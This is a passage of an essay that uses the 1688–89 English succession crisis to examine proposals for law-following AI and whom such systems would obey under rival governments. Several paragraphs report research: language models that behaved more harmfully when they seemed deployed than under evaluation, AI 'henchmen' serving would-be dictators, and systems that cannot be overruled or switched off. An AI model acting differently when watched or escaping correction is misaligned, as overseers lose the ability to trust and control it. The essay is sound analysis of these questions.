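On 12 December the peers at Whitehall order the customs collector to hand over money for guards. If he follows title, he refuses, because Parliament granted the customs to James for life and the peers have no power to spend them. If he follows possession or the institutions, he pays, because the peers are the only government in London. If he follows the rule of settled duties, he keeps charging merchants but locks the money up.

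On 17 December James is back at Whitehall and asks for the money himself. The collector can pay him under any of the rules, but under the possession rule he can do so only until the Dutch guards arrive. By midnight that rule requires him to pay William, although no law has changed since the afternoon.

On 1 January William demands the money. The peers and the former members have asked him in their addresses to manage the revenue, and that is enough for a collector who follows the institutions to pay him. A collector who follows possession would pay even without the addresses. A collector who follows title refuses. If James then sends a genuine letter from France asking for the money, that collector should try to send it to him there. A collector who follows settled duties keeps the money locked up.

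By 1 February William has a better case, because both Houses have asked him to continue governing. A collector who follows the institutions can pay him without knowing who is king.

On 13 February the order comes in the names of William and Mary. The collector now pays if he obeys whoever holds power or whoever the institutions recognise, and refuses if he obeys whoever has legal title. If he does only the tasks that nobody disputes, he has a new problem, because collecting the money, which had seemed undisputed, is now in question. The act of 23 February does not solve this, since members of the new Parliament are soon arguing about whether the grant of revenue to James ended with his reign.

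Parliament's temporary measure also needed William's assent, so it would not have reassured a collector who doubted William's title. After April 1690, the collector would have paid William under every rule except the one based on title, if he regarded the dispute as settled.

One man's £1,000 would have made little difference, but customs and excise together would have brought in roughly £210,000 between 11 December and 13 February, assuming revenue came in at an even rate. Human collectors would have disagreed about what to do, so only some of the money would have reached William. If one system had run every port and excise office, he would have received either all of it or none.

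### Why later validation could not guide anyone

Parliament eventually passed statutes that supplied much of the authority officials had lacked. Someone in 1691 could use them to work out who had acted lawfully, but a collector on 1 January 1689 could not, because Parliament had not yet passed them and would do so only if William won.

He might have tried to obey whoever a later parliament would recognise, but then he would have needed to forecast the winner. If he put William's chance of success at *p*, obeying William would turn out lawful with probability *p*, and obeying James with probability 1 − *p*. He should therefore have obeyed William whenever *p* was above one half. The strength of William's legal claim would have mattered only so far as it improved William's chances. This is the possession rule again, applied to future instead of present possession.

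The forecast could also be self-fulfilling. If most collectors expected William to win and paid him, he could pay his soldiers and would be more likely to win. If they expected James to return and withheld the money, William might have had to leave. Either way, the winner's parliament could have declared that the collectors had judged the law correctly.

Officials of the 1640s and 1650s had faced the same uncertainty. The Restoration government rejected the wartime ordinances but upheld court judgments from the republic, and officials had had no principle by which to predict which of their acts would remain valid.

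Retrospective statutes were still useful because they spared people punishment for reasonable decisions and kept old disputes out of court. Officials who expected an indemnity may also have been more willing to stay at their posts. But an indemnity gave an official no guidance on whom to obey, and one claimant's promise of indemnity would not protect him if the other won.

A rule made before the crisis would have been more useful. If Parliament had not repealed the Triennial Act of 1641, officials would have known whose summons to accept when the king called no parliament. The act would not have settled who was king, and a parliament summoned under it still could not have legislated without James. But the body debating his future would have met lawfully, without an invitation from William.

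### What proposals for law-following AI say

Legal scholars have begun to propose artificial systems that would face similar choices. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents, which do computer tasks as a human worker would, to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve, above all in government. A would-be dictator currently needs soldiers, police and civil servants, who may not cooperate. The paper warns that "AI henchmen", loyal to their superiors and indifferent to law, would remove that obstacle.

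Two arguments for constraining AI by law rather than ethics are that people largely agree on where law comes from and that law has procedures for resolving disputes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) repeat both in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, but do not include contested authority among the themes they report. In 1689 the two Houses largely agreed on sources, and argued from the same statutes and parliamentary records. But no body had accepted authority to decide between them, because they were arguing about whether there was a king to create one.

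*Law-Following AI* suggests that in unclear cases an agent might predict what a court would decide. It acknowledges that courts never hear some questions about executive power, and that an agent should not count a judge it could bribe, or a pardon it could obtain, as evidence that its conduct is legal. It does not consider what happens when the winner of the dispute appoints the judges. On 1 January 1689 an agent relying on precedent would probably have predicted a ruling for James, since the judges in Vane's case had treated an exiled king as king throughout his exile, but an agent predicting how the judges who actually sat that spring would rule would have favoured William, who had chosen them. Even before the invasion, from 1686, an agent using this method would have accepted the dispensing power on the authority of a bench that James had purged.

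The article comes closest to the problem in its list of questions for later research. It asks whether agents could refuse a president's official interpretation of the law, and whether an autocrat could use law-following agents for repression. It also warns that a single judge might change the behaviour of every agent at once, and suggests giving such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges. In each case it assumes that everyone knows who the president, the autocrat or the judges are. It does not discuss rival governments or a broken succession.

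Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, ask whether people must obey laws made by an illegitimate authority, but leave the question open. They do say that a well-designed system would refuse to carry out laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. That helps when an order is wrong whoever gives it, but an order to pay over customs money is unobjectionable in itself, and whether to obey it depends on who gives it.

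They also look to Hart's "secondary rules", the rules for making and changing other rules, as a partial answer to disagreements about law. This works while people accept those rules. In 1689 the rules for summoning parliaments and passing statutes had stopped working, because each required a king.

Their discussion of jurisdiction is more practical. A system might use its location and a regularly updated database to find the law that applies to it. An official in Edinburgh could have learned from such a database that William and Mary were not yet monarchs of Scotland on 13 February, but an official in London could not have learned from it whose statutes it should contain. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction applies, but they do not consider two governments that claim the same one. Whoever maintained the database could have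 settled the English succession for every system that consulted it.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, criticises the original proposal mainly on technical grounds. Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal part seems workable, since Spain and Britain already impose duties on funds and other bodies that are not legal persons. The greater doubt is whether a system that behaves lawfully in tests will keep doing so afterwards. In one experiment cited in the article, five of 25 language models were measurably more willing to produce harmful material when they appeared to be in real use than under evaluation. Those were earlier models, but the concern is especially relevant to an interregnum, when nobody has clear authority to supervise or correct a system.

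Hernandez Delgado argues that a system told to follow the spirit of the law must make moral and social judgements, which brings back the disagreements that following the law was supposed to avoid. The article mentions conflicting legal regimes only in passing and does not discuss who holds lawful authority, but this argument applies to 1689. By the letter of the law, James was still king. To conclude that the law's purpose required William, a system would have had to judge how badly James had governed and what the safety of the people demanded, and so would have been choosing the ruler for itself.

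Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers systems that write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it. Kolt calls the attempt to control them through law "dizzyingly circular", because they would help make the rules that bind them. Kolt does not discuss disputed successions, but the circularity would be at least as bad in one. If law depends on what officials accept, and most officials are copies of one system, that system could make someone the lawful king simply by accepting him as king. Kolt also warns that agents built on the same few underlying models may repeat one another's mistakes. The 1689 settlement, by contrast, needed the acceptance of thousands of people, each of whom could refuse it.

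*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a July 2026 paper about public acceptance rather than succession, defines legitimacy as an audience's recognition that someone holds power rightfully, and argues that law can encourage this recognition but cannot create it by decree. The spring of 1689 fits that description, since the act declaring the Convention a parliament left some taxpayers unpersuaded.

### Keeping James or serving an invader

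The obvious worry is that a law-deferring system would have kept James in power. Kolt fears that AI systems able to detect and punish every offence would crush civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform, and such a system might well have caught the seven men who invited William. A system bound to the lawful king could not have changed sides in November, as Churchill did. If such systems had done the coroners' work, they would have ignored William's letters, and the Convention would never have met.

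A law-deferring civil service could have stayed loyal to James and still refused to work for his church commission or to expel the fellows of Magdalen College. That might have removed some of the grievances that brought William to England. But it would not have stopped James from dismissing judges or replacing magistrates, because the law generally let him do so. If he had obtained a compliant parliament that way, a law-deferring system would have enforced the new statutes it passed.

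The opposite worry is that the system would have served any successful invader. Under the possession rule it would have obeyed William in 1689, Cromwell in the 1650s, and James again if he had retaken London. It would also have made invasion easier. William needed the cooperation of peers, voters and revenue officers, which gave him good reason to ask their advice, hold an election and listen to a declaration of the nation's rights before he became king. If every clerk and collector had obeyed him as soon as his troops secured the capital, he could have skipped much of this. He would still have wanted new taxes for his war with France, but he could have negotiated for them after becoming king.

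Serving the invader is the more dangerous fault in a system that runs much of a government, because it rewards the next invasion too. A system that keeps obeying an absent king at least leaves people to settle the dispute, so long as they can overrule it or switch it off. If they cannot, it may be just as dangerous, because England would have had an administration that answered only to James in France and no lawful way to replace it.

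Combining the rules would have done less harm than following any one of them. The collector could have kept taking the customs, held the money safely and paid it to William after 22 January, when both Houses asked him to continue governing. This would have delayed William's revenue by about five weeks without giving him the crown. But it would have worked only because the Houses were sitting and could ask him, and they had assembled because other officials had acted on letters that no law required them to obey.
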